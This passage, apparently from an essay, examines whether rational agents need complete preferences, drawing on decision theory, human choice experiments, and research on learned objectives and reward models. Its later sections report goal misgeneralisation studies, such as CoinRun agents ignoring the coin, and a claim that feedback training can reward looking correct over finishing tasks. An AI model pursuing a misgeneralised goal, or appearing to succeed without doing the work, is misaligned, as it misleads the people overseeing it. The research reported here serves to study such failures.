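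The theorems apply to agents that always choose the best option, however large the menu grows. They don't rule out finding the best option on any particular menu, since a program can memorise the answer. This standard judges an agent by its hardest cases, which may seem unreasonable. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara discusses a program that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. He says that stopping it after a minute and accepting a worse option may well be sensible, but it is not rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time.

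He also shows that insisting on this kind of rationality can lead to worse results. Suppose there are 100 equally likely events and 98 mills. The agent can set up each mill to run at full capacity either in one event unique to that mill or in two events shared by all the mills. An agent that considers each mill separately will choose the shared events, because they double that mill's chance of producing anything. All 98 mills then have a 2% chance of running together, and otherwise none of them runs. If each running mill produces one unit, the expected square root of total output is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. It would be 0.98 if every mill had its own event.

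A *greedy* method avoids this mistake. It chooses for each mill in order, taking its earlier choices into account and assuming that later mills will produce nothing. It gives the first mill the two shared events. For every later mill, a new event adds more to the score than repeating the shared events would, so the final score is 0.99. Camara proves that for a large class of objectives, including this one, the greedy method always achieves at least half the best possible score. Its choices fit no continuous utility function. Under another standard conjecture, no tractable agent whose choices fit a continuous utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score as the number of decisions grows.

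So an agent that wants √clips may get more of what it wants by not behaving like an expected-utility maximiser. This partly supports the path-choice objector, because although the function ranks every path, the agent sometimes can't use that ranking and has to adopt a shortcut that the function doesn't specify. The greedy method may also produce a different plan if the mills are in a different order. But the agent can judge shortcuts by how well they tend to serve its goal, and if it can't tell which is better, it can pick one.

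Camara's results are also indifferent to what the numbers stand for. An agent that adds up happiness person by person has as tractable a function as one that adds up paperclips mill by mill. If it also cares about the gap between the happiest person and the saddest, its function is no longer additively separable. If anything, computational limits seem to favour crude goals. (Even counting paperclips can become hard when the mills compete for the same steel, since adding such menus to Camara's collection can only reduce the number of tractable utility functions.)

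### Small worlds and unforeseen possibilities

People cope with large decisions mainly by leaving most of the world out of them. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected-utility theory one of its standard sets of axioms, acknowledged this. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, covering every state the world might be in. Savage thought this was ridiculous as a practical demand, and that nobody could plan even a picnic this way.

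Savage therefore distinguished the *grand world*, which includes everything that might matter, from the *small worlds* in which people actually make decisions. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The outcomes are things like a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, and they leave out later effects, such as any on the cook's career.

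Each small-world outcome stands for an enormous number of grand-world histories, so the cook's preference for six eggs over five ranks those histories only roughly. Savage admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Most of that judgement concerns what would happen, so the admission gives the path-choice objection less support than it seems to. The cook can leave his career out of the small world because the omelette won't affect it. If he suspected that his employer was coming to breakfast, the same preferences would give him a reason to include it.

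People sometimes leave out a possibility because it has not occurred to them. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this *limited awareness* in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). They define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. In an example adapted from Australia in the 1920s, they describe a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can keep uprooting prickly pear cactus by hand, or she can release a moth that may eat it. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but she doesn't consider that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself, or that she could use a chemical instead. The Australian moth did wipe out the cactus, but some other species introduced there to control pests turned out badly.

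The conservationist's goal already covers this case, because a moth that became a pest would be one more pest. She would count that outcome against the plan as soon as somebody mentioned it. She has no probability for it, though, and the usual theory of learning doesn't tell her how to get one. Under that theory, she should leave unchanged any beliefs that the new information doesn't directly affect. But as Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, theorists have stated this rule precisely only for cases where someone learns that a possibility they had already considered is true.

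In their book, they accept that noticing a new possibility can change an agent's beliefs radically and unpredictably. But they argue that agents can anticipate such changes, because people learn in which situations they are likely to overlook things. Similarly, a paperclip agent trying an unfamiliar kind of furnace could allow for surprises by predicting their effect on paperclip production from the effects of past surprises.

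Some discoveries do expose gaps in a goal. For example, learning about computer simulations might reveal a gap in the goal of an agent that had never thought of simulated paperclips. Steele and Stefánsson don't discuss how such an agent should fill the gap, because they take an agent's values as given.

### Preferences without complete worlds

Savage's small worlds are still defined in terms of a grand world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that an agent doesn't need a grand world. He opposes what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that a rational agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and a utility function that assigns each configuration a number. This view also requires that a computer be able to calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

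Requiring utility functions to be computable rules out some preferences that look simple. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day it presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can read the string until it finds the 1, then return 10. But if every digit is 0, the program will read forever, because no finite number of zeros proves that a 1 will never come.

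Demski's alternative is the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences attach to events, or propositions, such as "the steel arrives by rail". We can negate propositions and join them with "and" and "or" without building them out of complete worlds. A world would be a proposition detailed enough to settle everything, but the framework doesn't require any. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that one can always add further detail.

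The agent gives each proposition a probability P and a desirability U. For two propositions that can't both be true, these have to fit together as a weighted average:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose the steel will arrive by rail with probability 0.6 or by canal with probability 0.2, and the agent values arrival by rail at 100 and by canal at 60. Then "by rail or canal" must have a desirability of (0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) / 0.8, or 90. The agent can check this without describing any complete history.

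It can also handle the button. Let it start with a probability of a half that it will never press, a quarter that it will press on the first day, an eighth on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the chance that it ever will falls to a third, and its expected utility to about −3.3. After the second day the figures are a fifth and −6. It never has to evaluate the endless string of zeros. (Since pressing the button now is worth 10, it would of course do so at once.)

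Demski acknowledges that this does little to reduce the computation required, because the expectations can be extremely hard to calculate when the probabilities are complicated. A reviewer of his post doubted that they would often be computable when the utility function was not. For example, if someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed only if that program eventually stops, no computer can calculate the probability of a press to any desired accuracy. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, the betting-market algorithm that Taylor uses as a model. In that version, the agent may update its expectations in any way that others can't too easily exploit with a money pump. But if delay brings some real benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button for ever while still believing that it will press it one day.

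If Demski is right, the decision theorists can answer the path-choice objection without a utility function over world-histories. "I buy steel from the nearest mill" is a proposition, so it has a desirability, and the agent can choose the path with the highest desirability. This concedes a little to the objector, because the agent no longer derives its judgement of a path from a separate judgement of complete histories. But its judgement of the path must still be consistent with its judgements of the ways the path might turn out. An agent that cares only about paperclips can't coherently prefer the nearest mill unless it expects more paperclips from buying there.

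### Estimates and values in chess

An agent with limited computation has to rely on rough scores for things it doesn't ultimately care about, as chess programs do. The rules of chess sort all finished games into wins, draws and losses. To score unfinished games, programs traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Many modern programs instead use a neural network trained on a large number of positions.

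The chess rule that a knight is worth three pawns is an estimate of how much a knight helps to win games, although it sounds like a value judgement. If a program wins more often when it scores knights at 3.2, then 3 was too low. A program doesn't need the estimate when it can look up the result of perfect play, which computers have worked out for every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board, including kings and pawns.

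The value of a draw, however, is part of the program's goal, so no amount of computing can determine it. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, and another wins 40 per cent of the time and loses the rest. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a program that values a draw at 0.5 will take the draw, and one that values it at 0.3 will take the risk. Some programs have had a setting called *contempt* that works roughly like this. The right value depends on what the player wants from the game. A tournament player, for example, might need the half-point or might need a win.

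This suggests testing each of the other numbers in an agent's calculations by asking whether the agent would still need it if it could foresee every consequence. Just as the chess program still needs a value for a draw, the paperclip agent would still need λ, its weight on harm to the neighbours. It would not need rules of thumb about which mills to consider first, and an animal that wants to survive would not need filters like the bitter taste in Heylighen's example.

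The test is hard to apply. A chess program can play millions of games to improve its scores, but an agent planning the next thousand years of paperclip production cannot repeat those years. Two agents with the same goal and the same evidence might guess differently about whether keeping the neighbours friendly helps, and neither might ever find out who was right. An outsider could find it very hard to tell whether an agent values friendliness or merely guesses that it helps. But only an agent that was guessing would abandon friendliness on learning that it didn't help.

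In *orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains why engineers build agents around such estimates. One could build an agent from separate parts: a model of the world to predict what each action will do, a reward function to score the results, and a planner to find the best plan. Engineers could then replace the reward function without changing the other parts. But planning afresh at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems instead learn from their rewards how promising each situation is, or simply what to do in it, so most of the computation for planning happens once, during training. This makes them less flexible, because what a system has learned for one reward may be useless for another. In some systems even the knowledge of the world is specialised, because training on a single reward does nothing to preserve information that matters only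 for other goals.

Millidge concludes that we should not expect advanced AI to separate goals fully from intelligence, or treat that separation as the ideal. He distinguishes orthogonality *at runtime*, meaning that an agent can switch to any goal while operating, from orthogonality *in design*, meaning that engineers can build an agent for any goal. His argument concerns only runtime, and as one commenter objected, design is the core of the orthogonality thesis. A program trained to win at ordinary chess would be terrible at losing chess, a variant won by the first player to get rid of all their pieces, but engineers could train a second program from scratch to play it well.

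Specialisation makes it harder to say what an agent's goal is. In a chess program that searches ahead, a line of play that ends in checkmate overrides the points for a knight. Without the search, the program would make the moves that its training favoured. If its training had led it to overvalue knights slightly, it would sometimes give up a winning position to keep one, and it would have no separate record of its goal with which to correct the mistake.

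## Experiments on incomplete preferences in people

People have no separate record of their goals, so we have to infer from what they choose or say whether their preferences are complete. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, a summary of his thesis on indecisiveness, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume completeness. Under that assumption, a woman who orders tea rather than coffee must like tea at least as much. Without it, she may prefer tea, like the two equally, or have been unable to rank them and said "tea" because she had to order something. Forcing people to choose always produces an answer, even from those who have no ranking.

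Asking the same question again doesn't solve the problem. People often choose differently when they face the same risky decision repeatedly (Dohmen and Gerasimou 2025), and researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But a person may also change her answer because she pressed the wrong button, found the options equally good, or was new to the task the first time.

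Ties, where a person is indifferent between options, are common enough to make incomplete preferences hard to identify. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them tick as many items as they liked. Anyone who ticked a whole menu would receive a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason not to tick everything. A complete ranking fitted the choices of 100 people fairly well, though the standard was lenient and allowed up to 15 mistakes in 50 choices. Of those 100 rankings, 83 contained at least one tie. The design also treats people who tick everything as indifferent, when they might be unable to decide. An experiment on incomplete preferences needs a behaviour that distinguishes indecision from indifference.

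### Paying to wait

Someone who cannot rank two options might pay to delay choosing between them. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash at a small cost. As Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a subject could commit at once to the lottery or the cash, with the prizes raised by a small fixed amount, or keep both options at their original values and choose a week later. An indifferent person would commit, because a slightly improved lottery is better than either original option. This is the small-improvement test with real money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". However, a person with complete preferences might also wait if she thought her mood or her need for cash could change within the week.

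Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with headsets, about five years apart. Their main analysis covers 282 people, who saw every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. Some had to choose from each menu. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now", which would cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if that menu was later the one that counted. Changing an earlier choice would cost more, either £4 or £6. About 35 per cent of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half their menus.

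One person chose headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, and headset Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but deferred when offered both V and Z. This resembles the paperclip agent, which rejected Route A but could not rank B and C. For about 80 per cent of the people who deferred, a model that allows gaps in preferences fitted better than a complete ranking. The comparison slightly favours the model with gaps, because a person with a complete ranking would never pay to defer. That model fitted only 30 per cent of those who deferred perfectly.

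Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferring doesn't by itself prove that preferences are incomplete. In their first experiment, some menus offered only one headset, so there was nothing to decide. Yet of the 147 people who could defer and had passed a quiz on the instructions, 58 deferred on at least one of these menus. The main analysis leaves out those 58 people.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. In the main analysis, 57 per cent of those who had to choose never reversed a preference, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer. *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* gives similar figures, 56 and 72 per cent, without the exclusions for random behaviour and for deferring over a single headset. But anyone who skips hard menus has fewer chances to be inconsistent. When the researchers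 corrected for this by comparing their subjects with simulated people choosing at random, the scores were much closer, at 57 and 61. In a separate experiment with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference.

Their questionnaire on indecisiveness somewhat supports the idea that forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences. Among the most indecisive third of people, 47 per cent were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78 per cent when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

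### Leaving it to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the same two prizes with unknown odds. People could also leave the choice to a random device. A person who was exactly indifferent at one set of odds should have a preference once the odds changed, so she should use the device at most once. About half of the people used it more than once. This pattern conflicts with complete preferences only if we also assume *certainty independence*, roughly that mixing both options with the same sure amount doesn't change which is better.

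Some people may like leaving things to chance. To separate them from people who couldn't decide, Cettolin and Riedl ran a further experiment in which using the randomising device could cost a little. Someone who enjoys the toss has a reason to pay for it, but someone who uses it only because neither option is better does not. Of the people who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as though they liked randomising, and the rest could have been doing either. If those proportions held in the original experiment, about a quarter of all its participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl also tested whether mistakes or a wish to avoid regret could explain the pattern, and found that neither could.

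The same ambiguity affects a more striking result by Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*. They let people choose between a sure amount of money and a lottery with equal chances of paying $20 or nothing, or randomise between the two. They report randomising at every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90. Indifference between the two options could explain this at one of those amounts but not across the whole range. Over the whole experiment, most people randomised on most questions.

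This still doesn't show that they lacked a complete ranking. Under the independence axiom, a coin toss between two options can't be better than both. Someone who prefers the toss to both options violates the axiom, but her ranking may still be complete, with the toss at the top. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that Agranov and Ortoleva say this explanation can't be formally separated from incomplete preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, finds that people also randomise outside money lotteries, including in games, in choices that affect other people and in choices between earlier and later rewards.

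### Saying "I don't know"

The most direct way to test whether people's preferences are incomplete is to ask them. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had 639 Americans, recruited online, make 50 comparisons between gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later was a verb, and another if it wasn't. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

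Two of the gambles show how a gap in someone's preferences might arise. One paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. The other paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Suppose the chance of a verb is one in three, a common guess among the subjects. The average payoffs are then $10 and about $9.67, so someone who values money by the dollar takes the first gamble. Someone who values money by its square root scores the gambles at about 2.97 and 3.11, and takes the second, safer one. These are the paperclip agent's two attitudes to risk under "clips" and "√clips". A person whose attitude lies somewhere between them, but at no exact point, may be unable to rank the two gambles.

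To give subjects a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used their answers to predict which gamble they would take in a question they never saw, and based some of the payments on that prediction. The researchers left every "I don't know" answer out of the prediction. Subjects knew little about how the prediction worked, so some might have tried to outwit it, but several checks suggest that few did. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 per cent called the two equal and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones.

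In all, 39 per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but it made up only about 3 per cent of all answers. The most undecided person gave it 17 times in 50. One subject ranked every gamble by its average payoff, much as an agent that counts paperclips would, and reported ties exactly where the averages were equal. Nielsen and Rigotti found a similar overall share when they repeated the experiment with new subjects.

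They then told about 300 other people the odds, which were either one in three or one in two. If the gaps came from not knowing how likely a verb was, most should have disappeared, but 37 per cent of people still said "I don't know" at least once. The gaps therefore seem to come mainly from what people want, in this case how much risk they will accept, rather than from what they believe. This is the most useful part of the finding for the path-choice objector, because subjects who knew the prizes and the odds had no further facts to learn about the gambles.

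She might still have had a ranking she hadn't worked out. People took about ten seconds, on average, to say "I don't know". On Gustafsson's definition, a gap has to remain after someone compares the options, and people may not compare them much in ten seconds.

Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences that they don't notice. Subjects answered the same questions in two rounds, in random order, and one round didn't let them report a tie or a gap. When subjects stated a preference in the other round, they chose the opposite gamble in this one 14 per cent of the time. If every such reversal reveals a gap, 98 per cent of people have incomplete preferences. That figure is hard to accept, because random mistakes could also produce the reversals. A person with complete preferences who made mistakes 14 per cent of the time would have about one chance in a thousand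 of getting through 45 comparisons without a reversal.

The questions with the most reversals were also those where the most people said "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. This is better evidence of incomplete preferences, but people also make mistakes most often when choosing between options they value almost equally, so a complete ranking plus some carelessness could produce part of this correlation.

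How many people appear to have gaps in their preferences depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti mention early experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in which the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know", and only about 10 per cent of people showed indecision. In a study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87 per cent of subjects said they were "not sure" at least once. They still had to name the point at which they would switch between options, and only that point affected their pay. An estimate of around 40 per cent is therefore reasonable for simple gambles, but the figure can change with the method.

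### What people do when they can't rank

Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't choose between them and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Going home with neither was therefore the only option he ranked below another, even though keeping what one already has can look like a cautious way to handle a gap in one's preferences. On Sen's rule, he should have bought one of the encyclopedias, no matter which.

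Staying with the status quo in this way doesn't require any judgement between the two encyclopedias. A person who pays 50p to defer ranks waiting above choosing now, but this leaves the headsets unranked, and so does tossing a coin. A person who pays for the toss because she likes tossing is acting on a preference she already has, and a person who tosses because she is stuck doesn't need a new one. None of these choices is a value judgement in the sense the objection requires, which is a ranking that the person's goals had not settled.

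One possibility is that people construct a preference on the spot. In *Indecisiveness*, Qiu (2019) models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and reports an experiment that supports the model. In the headset experiments, the odds that people who had to choose would make an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. They may have been working out what they wanted as they went along, or just getting used to the task.

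Nielsen and Rigotti's timings give little sign of such work. In the forced round, people took about 7.7 seconds on average to choose between gambles that they said they couldn't rank in the freer round, and 7.6 seconds for gambles where they had stated a preference. If they had formed a lasting ranking in those seconds, their later answers should also have been consistent. But forced choices broke transitivity in 4.0 per cent of cases, against 1.7 per cent for stated preferences, so most of those subjects were probably picking. People also wouldn't normally call it a moral judgement to prefer $14 with some risk to a fairly safe $9.

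These people could plan and predict well enough to count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so intelligence evidently doesn't require a complete ranking. That counts against decision theorists who claim that intelligent agents in general have complete utility functions, though not against those who claim only that such agents are possible. But the evidence doesn't straightforwardly support the objection either, because these people still chose between options they hadn't ranked, which is where the objection says a value judgement is needed.

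Both points should be generalised cautiously, because the options were headsets, gift cards and gambles worth a few dollars, nothing close to a world-history. People may well have more gaps in their preferences when the options are harder to compare. In another of Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments, 76 per cent of 200 people said "I don't know" at least once, but the researchers had hidden some of the prizes and written others as long sums, so this mostly shows that people won't rank what they can't work out. Other intelligent agents may have more or fewer gaps than people, and may fill them differently.

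When the stakes are small, people also risk little by just picking. The Raiffas had a career at stake and took far more trouble over their choice. People who think that hard may form a ranking they didn't have before, but an experiment with ten-dollar gambles gives them little reason to try.

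## What training settles in a learned objective

Engineers rarely write out a utility function for a modern AI system. They choose a reward or collect examples of good behaviour, and training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well. Whatever the system ends up pursuing is its *learned objective*, which may differ from what its training rewarded. Training can cover only a tiny share of the situations a system might meet. One might therefore expect a learned objective to leave most situations unranked, in which case the path-choice objection would succeed against trained systems even if it fails against an ideal paperclip maximiser.

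But "unranked" is used for some very different cases. Suppose engineers train a self-driving lorry to carry steel from a port to a paperclip mill, and it comes to a junction unlike any in its training.

- It may have no stable disposition, and turn left one day and right the next.
- It may turn left every time, although turning right would have earned just as much reward in training.
- It may turn left every time because training included so many similar junctions that no lorry could have done well by turning right.

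A lorry that always turns left at the junction has a ranking of the options there. If the reward didn't determine that ranking, something else must have, such as the design of the network or the random numbers it started with. Only a lorry with no stable disposition at the junction lacks a ranking.

### Three reward functions that fit the same training

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a learner can infer about a reward function from different kinds of data. Often several functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is, so the reward function is only *partially identifiable*.

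Suppose a narrow lane past a school is shut throughout the lorry's training. Here are three reward functions the lorry might learn, with the total reward each gives to a route:

| Route | Time | Time and wear | Time and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Canal road | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at the port | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane past the school | 12 | 7 | −50 |

The functions agree on every route open in training, so they also agree on every comparison and every gamble between those routes. No amount of training data can distinguish between them. The lorry has nothing to check the lane's score against, much as Petersen's paperclip maximiser had nothing to check its final goal against. Yet each function is complete. It gives the lane a score, which determines what a lorry maximising that function will do when the lane opens.

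If the function is "time", the lorry will take the lane. Under "time and wear" or "time and safety", it will stay on the motorway, and nobody will notice that these two functions differ until roadworks close the motorway. Then the lorry will go past the school under "time and wear" and along the canal under "time and safety". Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same outcome.

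How much stays open depends on the data. If the learner sees only an expert who always takes the motorway, the canal road could be worth anything below 9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour fixes the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions best. Comparisons between whole journeys reveal more. If the person comparing them makes mistakes in a particular random pattern, and the learner has unlimited data, only two kinds of change remain possible. One is any change to the reward for steps that nobody could reach in training, such as driving down the lane. The other is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward R for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* with

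R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount for each step of delay. If we ignore the discount, the lorry gets a bonus on reaching a place and pays it back on leaving, so its total for the journey comes out the same. (With or without a discount, comparisons can't reveal the change if Φ is equal at every starting point.)

The judge's mistakes show the learner how much the routes differ in value. If a judge often confuses routes A and B but hardly ever confuses B and C, the learner can infer that the difference is larger between B and C. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order, and as the example of the three routes to paperclips showed, an order doesn't settle choices that involve risk. For a lorry that stays in its training environment and only needs the best policy, error-free comparisons are the main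 kind of data that may not be enough to identify that policy.

A lorry's learned reward function can fail in a new environment, even on familiar roads. Suppose that in training a road takes the lorry to the mill nine times in ten and otherwise into a ditch. One reward function gives 10 for the mill and 0 for the ditch. Another gives 5 for the mill and 45 for the ditch. Both average 9, so a learner who only watches what an expert does can't distinguish them. In an icy winter, when half the journeys end in the ditch, the averages are 5 and 25, and a lorry that maximises the second function will choose icy roads. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for learning from demonstrations, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The proof assumes that rewards can vary with where an action leads, and it concerns only what the data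 guarantee. A real learning algorithm may be biased towards sensible functions and never learn one that rewards the ditch more than the mill.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on such biases uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training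 rewarded.

"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" had all earned the same reward in training. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the system contained a function that gave every screen a number, but the agent's behaviour didn't follow that function, and inferring its preferences from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

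In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never required a choice between colour and shape, but the agent still had a fairly firm disposition to follow colour.

Langosco and colleagues also show how an agent behaves without such a disposition. For each path through a small grid, they compared the explanation that the agent was aiming at some square with the explanation that it was following a rule with no aim. They put the probability that the agent was goal-directed at 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old position, and at 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random once they changed its starting point. The second agent is a better example of an unranked situation, but it is no longer doing anything intelligent.

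A little variety in training can settle the question. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it. The reward had then determined what the agent would do where it had never seen a coin, at least given how such networks learn. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the altered levels and came to pursue the coin correctly without new information about rewards.

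*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why variety in training may not be enough if it is too rare. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most about a thousandth of its average reward, which may be too little for training ever to correct. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest *regret* across situations, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. It proves that an agent trained to be nearly optimal by this standard can't misgeneralise in the same way. The proof assumes that training can find the situations that expose the wrong goal.

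A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two objectives make the same policies best throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere, there is a capable agent that does as well as possible in training and then pursues the wrong objective. The lemma doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related danger for agents built on language models, that training on human feedback may reward looking correct rather than finishing the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the learned objective and the intended one can affect many actions before anyone detects it. One remedy is to score each step of the agent's reasoning. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics,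 where a person or program can check each step, and according to the survey, it doesn't show that scoring would expose an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

### Preferences that no reward required

The clearest recent evidence about what agents prefer outside their training still comes from maze experiments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained again with a different object. No maze in either round contained more than one object, so the agents were never rewarded for choosing one object over another.

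Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They used all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. For each pair they recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts. They wanted to know whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices, using the formula

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

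An agent has about a 73 per cent chance of choosing an option that scores 1 point higher than the alternative, and about an 88 per cent chance if it scores 2 points higher. So if red crosses score 1 point higher than blue rings, and blue rings score 1 point higher than black diamonds, the agent should choose the cross over the diamond about 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent whose preferences were circular.

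When Brown and Young estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the rest. Brown and Young point out that nothing in the training objective required the scores to fit this well.

Agents usually valued shape more than colour, and their preferences also depended on earlier training. They went on valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals alone. They fitted it only to agents with one round of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

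This complicates the idea of a ranking that training "did not determine". The reward left open how the agents would choose between unfamiliar objects, but the training process as a whole, including the kind of network and the order of the goals, settled much of this. An engineer who knew the process could have predicted many of the agents' choices.

Brown and Young used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, in toy mazes. They trained each agent from a single random starting point, so they couldn't directly measure how much chance alone would change an agent's preferences. Their scores also can't show that the preferences are complete, because any set of scores ranks every pair. If an agent chooses each of two objects half the time, the formula gives them equal scores, whether the agent is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. Unlike the headset and gamble experiments on people,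 the maze experiment wasn't designed to separate those possibilities.

### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models often train a neural network, called a *reward model*, on people's comparisons between answers so that it can score new ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model turns any sequence of text into a single number. It will score a recipe, a threat or a page of random letters. Its ranking is therefore complete in the formal sense, even for texts unlike any that people compared.

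Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, its *base model*, which affects the scores the reward model gives. Christian and colleagues describe an earlier study that scored every word and word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation among ten leading reward models.

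Christian and colleagues also tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of such questions, using established lists of words about achievement ("agency") and relationships ("communion"). Of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group, an average of five concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama group, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The two families of base models already differed in this way before training on comparisons. To rule out differences in the comparison data as the cause, they trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again, and they call it "surprisingly durable".

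One-word answers are an unusual test, and reward models may agree far more on ordinary answers. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a milder effect with full answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to score text from their own base model, or its relatives, higher than other reward models did. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

When people's comparisons leave a question open, the reward model still gives a score, which depends partly on the base model. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values as well as performance. A developer who picked Llama because it was cheap to run might tilt the scores towards freedom over love without having compared the two.

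A reward model's complete ranking still doesn't give the language model a complete utility function. The usual method of training balances the reward against staying close to the original language model. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

(original probability of the answer) × e^(β × reward),

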